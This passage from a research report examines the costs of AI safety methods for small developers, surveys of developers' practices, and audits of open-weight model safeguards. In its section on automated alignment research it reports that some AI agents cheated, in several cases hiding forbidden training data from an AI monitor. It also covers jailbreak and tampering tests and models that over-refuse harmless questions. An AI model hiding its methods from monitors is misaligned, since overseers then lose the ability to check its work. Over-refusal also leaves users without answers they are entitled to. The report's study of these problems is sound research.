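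Probes need little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

| | First system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
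| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of requests |
| Human attack testing | Over 3,000 hours, on an early version | About 1,700 hours |

The overhead figure of about 1 per cent comes from Anthropic's summary of the work, *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The paper itself reports 3.5 per cent of the older system's 23.7 per cent overhead, or about 0.8 per cent. The new architecture probably explains only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38 per cent, because the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

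This greatly reduces c, which matters most to developers with a lot of traffic. In the invented example, cutting c to a fortieth would save the large company $975,000 a year and the startup $975, but the startup would still have to train and test the classifiers.

That work looks substantial. Fourteen of the 29 people who wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++* worked on infrastructure for the probe and classifiers. The attack testing took about 1,736 hours, close to a full working year for one person. Some of this was research that a startup could skip, but the startup would still need its own examples and testing because its model and users differ. It would also need access to the model's internal computations, which open-weight models provide but hosted ones normally don't. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their approach for security, so part of R also remains.

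### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Part of the cost is finding out whether a model needs a safeguard at all. A developer who releases a capable model might want to know whether it can help someone break into a computer network. The testing software may be free, but running it requires computing power and people who can interpret the results.

*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports the cost per attempt. A model succeeded in 1.7 per cent of attempts on a challenge involving badly used cryptography, and each attempt cost $3.81. On a challenge that required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in about 4.2 per cent of attempts, which cost $40.18 each.

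Such low success rates make testing expensive, because a model that can do something dangerous will usually fail on a single attempt. A tester would need about 175 attempts at the cryptography challenge, costing $667, and about 71 at the network challenge, costing around $2,850, to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success on each. Fifty similar challenges would cost between about $33,000 and $143,000 in computing alone, although a tester could stop early on any challenge the model solved.

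Tests of general ability are also expensive when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, one academic leaderboard's 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000. A single pass through GAIA, a test for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model. Another group found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, depending on how the tester set up the agent.

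Tests run on small budgets can also produce wrong results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with Irregular on cybersecurity tests and found that recent models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times more text than standard tests allow. Until late 2025, extra budget had rarely changed the results. AISI has since reported that modest, fixed budgets can also understate ability in other fields, including software engineering and mathematics. A small developer that runs the cheap version of a test may therefore mistake a model that ran out of budget for a harmless one.

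Staff time is harder to price. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outside testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. Three people working for three weeks at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $54,000, and if the paper is right, their testing would still lack depth. Some professional testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. A developer testing its own model wouldn't have to wait for access before a release, but it would need the same skills.

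Most small developers don't need tests this demanding. A startup that adapts a weak open model for homework help can reasonably rely on tests of the original model, as long as its own training adds no dangerous knowledge. The cost of these tests matters most to small groups that train or substantially strengthen capable models.

### How much a developer will give up

Whether a developer accepts F + cN + U depends on how much it is willing to sacrifice. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a June 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a model in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Within that limit, the developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

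In the model, there are two ways to make such a developer safer. Researchers can invent better methods, so that the same sacrifice produces more safety. Or someone can get the developer to sacrifice more, for example by showing it evidence of a risk or having valued employees threaten to leave. Publishing a safety method belongs to the first approach.

The post gives no equations, but a simple one shows what its model implies for a developer with almost no safety budget. Let B be the budget and e the safety each dollar buys, so total safety is eB. Improving methods by a small amount Δe adds BΔe, which is close to zero if B is close to zero, however good the new method is. Raising the budget by ΔB adds eΔB, which can be large if good methods already exist.

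Fixed costs make the prediction more pessimistic, because a developer can't buy part of a working classifier. It adopts the method only if the total cost, F + cN + U, is no more than its safety budget, B. In the invented example, a startup with a safety budget of $20,000 would use the hosted service. One with $5,000 would use none of the arrangements in the table, even though the hosted service would cost it 70 per cent less than working from the paper.

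Under the model, however, even a developer with no budget will adopt a method that costs nothing overall or pays for itself. ThinkSafe, for instance, slightly improved one model's reasoning, so its U there was negative. If a school refuses to buy a homework tutor without a content filter, the filter brings in money. Publication is therefore most likely to help developers with tiny budgets when the method is nearly free to install or when customers already want it.

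A small budget can also have different causes, which call for different responses. Shlegeris distinguishes a developer who shares the reader's concerns but is under pressure from one who cares much less about them. A startup about to run out of money may be the first kind, and a subsidy could let it do what it already wanted to. A developer who doesn't care about the risk would probably spend any flexible help on its product, so it needs a reason to act, such as a customer's demand or a legal duty.

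Shlegeris also explains that the model fails when a developer adopts safeguards to satisfy someone else. The developer will then choose whatever satisfies that person most cheaply, which may have little to do with safety. A startup whose largest client sends a safety questionnaire, for example, has a reason to buy the product that lets it tick the most boxes. Shlegeris was writing about catastrophic risks at major AI companies, so applying the model to startups extends it. But this failure seems at least as likely at startups, since few clients can check whether a safeguard works.

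### Using AI in place of scarce staff

Much of F is skilled people's time, so a small developer would gain a lot if AI could do that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI could do one kind of it: finding training methods that correct a known fault in a model. They used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to improve open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

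They chose ten faults that public tests can already measure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain a needless advantage |
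| Deception | States under pressure what it has shown it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

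For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to an AI monitor, which rejected any method that copied a stronger model's answers or used test data. An approved method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on each other's code.

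The score measures how much of the gap to perfect safety a method closes. On each test this is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this value over three to five tests, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

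For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all reappeared when an AI auditor talked with the models.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

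The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so benefits from luck. The experiment shows that agents can produce good methods through a lot of trial and error, but not that they have better ideas than a person would after the same number of tries.

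For a small developer, the price may matter more. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 cost of one researcher's eight-hour day. Training 150 methods for half an hour each adds 75 chip-hours, and the surveys, monitors and scoring cost extra. The total is probably a few thousand dollars at most. The team published its code and tests.

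The agents needed supervision too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to hide forbidden training data from the monitor. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating.

In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, they raised its score on an audit of the ten failures to 65 per cent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only these ten failures, so the result doesn't mean the agents had nearly replaced that training.

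The approach depends on a trustworthy test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that without one, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. They are writing about research on aligning much more powerful AI, but a small company without a safety specialist would struggle to spot such errors in its own work.

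AI can therefore do much of the work of choosing and coding a training method, but less of the work of deciding what to measure. The company with the homework tutor could probably use these agents to make its model less sycophantic, because tests for sycophancy exist. It has no such test for its filter and would have to build one from its own pupils' questions.

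## What small developers say they do and what stops them

In the invented example of the startup and its classifier, most of the bill was the fixed cost of skilled work. If real companies are similar, small developers are likely to mention a lack of staff and time more often than the price of computing.

Researchers have asked developers many questions about responsible AI, but few about specific safety methods. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found that awareness has grown and more companies use toolkits and guidelines, but staff still lack training, support from their organisations and tools that suit their daily work.

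Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review also left out studies that covered only academic researchers, so it provides little evidence about university groups.

### High concern, few early checks

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of obstacles. Downstream developers build products on models that someone else made, or train those models further. The researchers interviewed 16 of them for about an hour each and surveyed another 86. They compared the developers' concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

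When the interviewers asked about "AI safety", people talked about invented facts, leaked private data, bias and unreliable answers. If someone moved on to superintelligence, the interviewers steered the conversation back. The findings therefore cover everyday failures, such as those of a homework tutor, but not dangerous capabilities.

The survey respondents rated eight kinds of failure as important, with averages between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5. The interviewees' practices were less consistent. Fourteen of the 16 described testing for failures, and 11 described adjusting the model or its prompts until the results improved, but only five mentioned reading up on a model's risks and only three mentioned looking at what was in the datasets. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers' checks before choosing a model are often inadequate. An open-source developer told them that many people pick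 Meta's models and "don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

A small developer who skips the check gives up the one chance to benefit from someone else's pretraining filter.

However, the finding about early checks rests on the 16 interviews alone, and an interviewee who didn't mention a check may still have done it. The survey covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded both the early checks and the filtering of inputs and outputs, which seven had mentioned. One of those seven, at a medium-sized company, described using Llama Guard, Meta's free guard model, to check what a language model writes. This is a clear example of a developer using a published safety method, but the survey didn't measure how common it is.

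Respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use of their software least important, yet it played a part in 31 per cent of the incidents in the database. They also reported testing for misuse less often than for faults in the model's own behaviour. The survey and the incident data are only loosely comparable, because respondents may not have built any of the systems in the database.

### The obstacles developers name

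Gao and colleagues turned the difficulties that came up in the interviews into 11 statements and asked the survey respondents how far they agreed with each, from 1 to 5. These are the ones that bear most on adopting a published method:

| Obstacle | Average rating | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of staff | 4.26 | 5 |
| Poor documentation of models and datasets | 4.26 | 4 |
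| Gaps in technical knowledge | 4.21 | 3 |
| Lack of tests and benchmarks | 4.09 | 6 |
| Unclear policies | 4.01 | 6 |
| Shortage of money and time | 4.00 | 6 |
| Loss of performance | 3.72 | 3 |

The order of the top few complaints means little. Assuming the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.9, each average would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. Respondents were also reacting to a ready-made list of plausible complaints, which people tend to agree with.

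Lost performance received a low rating, though about 64 per cent of respondents agreed that it was a problem and 14 per cent disagreed. Yet in experiments by Huang and colleagues, safety fine-tuning cut one reasoning model's accuracy almost in half. The rating may be low because few respondents had tried anything so drastic, and developers who have never put a model through safety training can't report how much worse it became.

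The ratings fit the prediction that skilled work is a larger barrier than computing, but they aren't evidence that the barrier is higher for small firms, because Gao and colleagues don't split the survey results by company size or report the size of respondents' companies. They do report size for the interviewees, seven of whom worked at large organisations, three at medium ones, five at small ones and one on an open-source project. They had contacted members of larger organisations first.

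Some of the interviews point to a problem specific to small firms. One interviewee said "we don't have a big budget" and attributed this to the company being small. Gao and colleagues also contrast a large company that requires staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them with a small team that relies on a verbal agreement to keep devices with sensitive data in the office. But they list the supposedly large company as small elsewhere, so this contrast is not good evidence about size.

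### Startups with ethics principles

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed founders and senior staff at AI startups between January and March 2021. The startups had an average of 36 employees. The researchers contacted 3,790 startups, and 225 (6 per cent) responded. Of the 160 firms in the main analysis, 93 (58 per cent) had a set of ethical AI principles.

The survey also asked whether firms had made sacrifices for those principles. Thirty-seven had turned down business, 33 had stopped using certain training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the firms with principles had done at least one of these, but many had done none. Some of those may never have faced a conflict with their principles.

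Because 94 per cent of the startups didn't reply, the true share with principles could be quite different. Founders who were proud of their principles may have been keener to answer. Bessen and colleagues adjusted their estimates for firms' age and location but couldn't adjust for attitudes.

Startups that worked with other technology firms to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and those that had put effort into complying with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 24 points more likely. Both groups were also more likely to have acted on their principles. The data-sharing startups were 23 points more likely to have turned down business, and those with GDPR experience were 18 points more likely to have dropped training data.

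The survey can't show that a powerful partner or a law makes startups behave more ethically. It took place only once, so it can't show whether the principles or the partner came first, and technology firms may prefer partners that already have principles. A startup that sells to hospitals may write principles to reassure its customers, and would have to deal with privacy law anyway because it handles sensitive data. The models also explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in which startups had principles.

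The evidence on funding is weaker still. According to the paper's abstract, startups with funding beyond the first "seed" round were more likely to have principles. But in the main regressions, startups with institutional investors at that later stage were 25 points less likely to have them. The positive result comes from an extra term, worth 37 points, for firms that had such investors and had also raised money before the end of 2019. Even with that term, these firms are about 17 points below firms with neither kind of funding, because the separate estimates for each kind are negative. The abstract of the version published later that year, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), omits the claim about funding.

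*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports on a larger set of 376 responses, with a response rate of 8 per cent. Of these startups, 59 per cent had principles. Impink doesn't say whether the 376 include the original 225, so the similar percentage may not be independent confirmation. Data-sharing was again more common among startups with principles. Almost half of the startups shared data with a technology firm, but only 15 per cent shared it with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

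Impink also found that having principles was unrelated to later funding, but startups that took costly actions, such as dropping data or turning down business, tended to raise more. Investors may reward startups that act on their principles, but startups with good prospects may also find it easier to turn customers away.

Ethics principles are only a rough proxy for safety methods. Bessen and colleagues did not ask about guard models, safety fine-tuning or tests for dangerous capabilities. Their closest question was whether a firm had stopped using certain training data, which could mean anything from removing dangerous text to deleting customers' photographs. The surveys are better evidence of whether startups will give something up for ethical reasons than of which safeguards they use.

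### Whether smaller companies know less

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, compared companies of different sizes. In August and September 2024, they surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, 307 of whom had experience developing AI. About two-thirds came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest from online forums.

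The survey asked how familiar people were with nine ethics principles, such as privacy and transparency, and eight governance initiatives, such as the EU's AI Act. Among respondents with development experience, those at companies with one to five employees were some of the least familiar with both, but so were those at companies with more than 100. The differences between company sizes were statistically significant for the governance initiatives but not for the principles (p = 0.14).

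Baldwin and colleagues suggest that the smallest companies may lack resources, while large ones may leave such matters to a policy team. The results don't show that people at smaller companies consistently know less. The estimate for the smallest companies is also rough, because only 9 per cent of the whole sample, or about 38 people, worked at one.

The written answers suggest that being small has advantages too. A manager at a company with fewer than five workers said it was easy, for now, to keep information up to date. By contrast, a tester at another company said the company did no risk assessments because "we currently lack the resources and processes needed".

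Baldwin and colleagues found that developers who knew more about ethics principles and governance initiatives said they considered ethics more often in their work. Years of experience made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for this knowledge. This gives some support to publication, which might change what developers do if it spreads knowledge. But people who already care about ethics probably read more about it, and the study relied on participants' own reports of both their knowledge and how often they considered ethics.

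Those reports may overstate what developers do. About 68 per cent of the experienced group said they considered ethics principles "always" or "often". But one AI researcher said of the ethics statements in research papers, "Honestly I lie", and described repeating the same two sentences about there being no risk, because nobody considers the actual risk. This is only one anonymous answer. Baldwin and colleagues also removed 24 participants whose answers looked AI-generated, and acknowledge that they may have missed others.

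About 60 per cent of the developers surveyed chose access to guidelines and best practices as something that would help them bring ethics into their work, and 55 per cent chose working with ethicists and legal experts. Publication can supply the guidelines, but the experts have to work with each company separately.

### Open projects and hobbyists

Developers outside companies might also use published methods. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects, which included volunteer efforts, research institutes, startups and large technology companies. The interviews covered how people collaborate, why they take part and how projects make decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

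Linåker and colleagues found that a small, selected group usually does the early work on a model, and that wider participation comes after release. A volunteer who knows about pretraining filters will therefore often arrive too late to add one, but could still help with safety fine-tuning or testing.

Keeping a safeguard working may be harder. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research that found Hugging Face users gather around a new model and soon move on to the next. People there change models mostly to improve performance, whereas maintenance of ordinary open-source software typically includes more bug fixes. A safeguard that fits only one model may soon have nobody to maintain it.

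Hobbyists are almost absent from this research. When Gao and colleagues looked for interviewees on Hugging Face, they left out organisations labelled as communities or universities, though they contacted individuals with paid accounts. They interviewed three people from open-source projects but discarded two of those interviews because the answers weren't useful. Bessen and colleagues drew most of their sample from startups that had already received funding.

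In their position paper on child sexual abuse material, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) list moderating the hobbyist ecosystem among the most urgent open problems. They also say that research on strengthening safeguards against harmful prompts and outputs is "broadly lacking" for open-source models. These are specialists' judgements, not findings from a survey of hobbyists. We don't know how many hobbyists have heard of published safety methods or would use them.

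Kale and colleagues also describe a legal obstacle that publishing methods would not remove. Prompting a model for such material is illegal in the United States, even for testing, so developers either test with harmless stand-ins or do not test at all. An accurate classifier needs real examples, which most organisations are not legally allowed to hold. A large company might arrange limited access through a reporting hotline or the police, but a hobbyist would probably struggle to.

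### Which obstacles publication can remove

Publication can most clearly help developers who don't know that a method exists. Surveys measure this problem poorly because developers who have never heard of guard models won't report trouble installing them. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research that found many people who reuse models read machine learning papers, so publications reach at least some of them.

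But Gao and colleagues also think developers already face more new techniques and policies than they can keep up with. Such developers may not read another paper. The team instead proposes a regularly updated checklist of specific actions for each stage of development. They accept safety engineers' warning that a checklist can't replace a proper hazard analysis, but think one would be a useful stopgap for small companies and open-source projects that have no formal process.

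Publication can also fix unclear guidance. One interviewee's rules banned any "untrusted third-party library" without clearly defining the term, so staff had to decide for themselves what counted. If someone published a good definition, every company could copy it. Publication can fix poor documentation too, but the model's original developer has to supply the missing information, because no one else knows what went into the model's training.

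Published tests would help less because they may not match a developer's product. One interviewee said public benchmarks often don't fit the tasks and domains that matter to a project.

Publishing a method doesn't give developers staff or time, although good code and instructions reduce the hours needed to implement it. The shortage may be easing. These surveys all date from 2025 or earlier, and in later experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents found better training methods for a few dollars an hour. A startup that said in 2024 that it had nobody to build a filter might answer differently now.

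Surveys probably understate how often developers lack an incentive to work on safety. The 11 obstacles in the survey by Gao and colleagues didn't include a lack of interest or of customer demand, and few people would tell a researcher that they don't care about safety. Hints of this problem appear in the interviews and written answers. One manager told Baldwin and colleagues that the company builds what its clients require and can't control how they use it. An interviewee told Gao and colleagues that disclaimers were a way to avoid responsibility for failures. Another, who worked on banking software, said that customers there put privacy first. That developer has a commercial reason to look for published privacy methods, but developers whose customers never ask about safety may not use even free safety methods.

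## Which published safeguards appear in released open-weight models

Outsiders can check what developers say in surveys against the models they release. They can download and test an open-weight model, which usually comes with a model card that describes its training, uses, tests and limits. Most research on these releases covers large companies, so it provides little direct evidence about small developers, but it can show whether well-funded developers use published safety methods.

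### What ten popular models document

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten popular open-weight models. Using Hugging Face's download figures from 15 October 2025, they found the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released a general-purpose model that year, and took each one's most downloaded model. They then looked for five kinds of safeguard that matter particularly when anyone can hold the weights:

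- Data curation for safety keeps harmful material out of the training data.
- Tamper-resistant training makes it harder for someone to undo a model's safeguards by training it further.
- Tampering evaluations test how dangerous a model becomes after someone has modified it.
- Staged deployment gives people limited access before the full release.
- Provenance methods help to trace where a model came from and how others have changed it.

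| Model | Developer | Data curation for safety | Tampering evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
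| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a university group | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten developers documented data curation, and only OpenAI documented a tampering evaluation. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance methods. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The reports for two of them, FLUX and Wan2.x, mention data curation in one to three sentences. The reports for the other four mention none of the five safeguards.

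The table measures how much developers wrote about their safeguards, not how well those safeguards work. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. They also note that some passages they counted as data curation describe later safety training rather than filtering of pretraining data. The table credits OpenAI with a paragraph, for example, but its model card covers the pretraining filter in one sentence. Probably fewer than six developers are therefore known to filter pretraining data.

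The table also leaves out some safeguards. Casper and colleagues excluded ordinary safety fine-tuning, and they excluded guard models because anyone running an open-weight model can switch them off. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all released guard models alongside their main ones. A startup could use these to protect its own users, even though they wouldn't stop a malicious person with a copy of the weights.

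Casper and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gaps: developers may not use these methods, they may use them without saying so, or effective methods may not exist yet. The last reason could explain the lack of tamper-resistant training, in which case leaving it out isn't necessarily a sign that a company neglects safety. When independent teams attacked models protected by such training, even the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of further training. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

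That explanation is less convincing for tampering evaluations, because OpenAI did one. Casper and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning attack may cost only tens of dollars in computing. A thorough evaluation costs more because it needs specialists and suitable data, and the field has no standard procedure. But Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have specialists and could afford the data. They may instead have run such tests privately, or thought their models too weak to need them.

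### Counting safety words in 500 model cards

A larger but less detailed study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found model cards for 498 (99.6 per cent) and safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2 per cent). Only 106 (21.2 per cent) had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model.

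The 75.2 per cent figure may be too high, because it appears to come from a keyword search and many of the keywords are ordinary words. Chae and colleagues grouped the keywords into 12 kinds of risk. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "capabilities" also counts towards information security, and any word beginning with "environment" counts towards environmental impact. A model card containing the phrase "strong coding capabilities in any Python environment" would therefore count towards three categories without mentioning safety. The two most common categories in the results were information security, with 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with 256, which are the two that include "capabilities".

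Keyword counting can also miss real safeguards. The list doesn't include "refuse", "jailbreak", "red-teaming" or "guardrail", so the search could find no match in a developer's statement that it trained a model to refuse unsafe requests and then hired people to attack it. It also misses safeguards that a developer describes only in a separate technical report.

The count of use policies has a similar problem. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because the model cards don't mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, so including them would raise the share of models with a policy from 21.2 to 40.4 per cent. However, leaving them out is reasonable if the count is meant to show what a downstream developer would learn from the card.

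Even a model card that discusses safety may not help much. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and don't describe any tests or the conditions in which the safeguards failed. A developer choosing a model for a homework tutor couldn't use such a warning to compare two candidates.

One of their findings probably holds despite these problems. The number of safety keywords varied with the company that made the model, but the model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Meta's and Google's model cards contained many of the keywords and Qwen's contained few. Noise in the keyword count would weaken any relationship with popularity, but it didn't hide the differences between companies. Developers seem to follow their company's habits, and those who document more don't appear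 to get more downloads.

### Grades for nine well-funded companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed source on differences between named companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

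Staff at the institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which returned it. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score out of 4.3.

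The table below shows the overall grades and three pieces of the evidence. A safety framework is a company's published plan for identifying and responding to serious risks. AIR-Bench is a Stanford test of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse under laws or company policies. Its score is the share that the model refuses appropriately.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Weights of its leading model | AIR-Bench |
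|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Closed | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Closed | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Closed | 0.77 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Closed | Not available |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | No | Open | 0.94 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | No | Closed | 0.86 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes | Closed | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | Open | 0.78 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | Open | 0.40 |

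The three companies that release the weights of their leading models all scored badly, and the index found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of those models. It also found none in the older or smaller open-weight models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba.

The overall grades are a poor measure of which safeguards a company uses. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Some indicators have even less to do with safeguards, such as whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company with excellent safeguards could lose marks for disagreeing with that statement. The institute also campaigns for AI laws, and launched a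 multimillion-dollar national campaign in early 2026.

Some of the test results in the index should also be compared with care. On HELM Safety, another set of Stanford tests, Google's model scored zero on a bias test, but its average leaves that test out. Mistral's average includes the same test, on which its model scored 0.14. Leaving it out would raise Mistral's average from 0.67 to about 0.8.

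Companies with low grades have objected to the index, though without much detail. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that it had contacted Mistral many times about the survey. xAI answered reporters' questions about the previous edition with an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

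Mistral is right that parts of the index suit closed models better. A company that hosts its own model can monitor users, while one that releases the weights can't see most of them. But this doesn't explain Mistral's low AIR-Bench score. Z.ai also releases the weights of its leading models and has no safety framework, yet its model scored highest of the eight tested. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a well-documented method, and Z.ai's result suggests that a company can use it on an open-weight model.

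Mistral may have chosen to build a model that refuses less. XSTest, which is part of HELM Safety, includes harmless questions that sound harmful. Mistral's model scored 0.94 on it, while Z.ai's scored 0.46, the lowest of the eight, so Z.ai's model probably rejects many reasonable questions. This lost usefulness is part of the safety tax. Alibaba's leading model scored 0.97 on XSTest and 0.86 on AIR-Bench, so the loss isn't inevitable.

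### Unable or unwilling

A developer is unable to use a safeguard if it wants to but lacks the money, staff, computing power or knowledge. It is unwilling if it could use the safeguard but chooses not to, perhaps because it thinks the risk is small or expects the safeguard to annoy customers. Publishing a method can help developers who lack knowledge, and sometimes those who lack money, but it does much less for unwilling developers.

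Comparing developers with different resources can help separate the two. EleutherAI, a non-profit, helped build the *Deep Ignorance* filter, which O'Brien and colleagues documented in detail and which added little to the computing needed for training. If a non-profit and its partners could do this, DeepSeek and LG could presumably have filtered their data and briefly described the filtering.

However, the comparison doesn't show that any small group could do the same. EleutherAI had the support of a government institute and a leading university, as well as a large computing contract. It was building research models, so it had no customers to lose if the filter removed something useful. A company with less generous partners, or with paying users, would face a harder decision about whether to filter.

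Safety frameworks provide a clearer test, because writing one costs very little compared with training a leading model. Four of the nine companies in the index still haven't published one. Following a framework is more expensive than writing it, since it may require testing, stronger safeguards or a delayed release. A company that declines to write one may therefore be avoiding these obligations rather than the cost of writing it.

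Even a company with a framework may not report whether it complied. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released its most advanced series of models with open weights but published no assessment against its own framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one, and Meta may have done the assessment privately, but it clearly had the staff to write up the results.

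Mistral's leaders seem to disagree with the company's critics about what AI safety should involve. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no testing of dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the debate over AI safety obscures failures in how companies develop and deploy powerful systems, according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Mistral has far less money than Google, so limited resources may still play some part. But a chief executive who thinks the debate is about the wrong problem is unlikely to change course because of another paper on capability testing.

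Competition can also make companies less willing to add safeguards. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. Companies with better safety records respond to competition too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

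These cases make it likely that large developers leave out some safeguards by choice. The evidence is strongest for frameworks and refusals, where other companies have shown what is possible, and weakest for pretraining filters, which a company may use without describing them. More open publication would do little to close these deliberate gaps, because these companies already employ people who can read and apply the papers.

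### How far this applies to small developers

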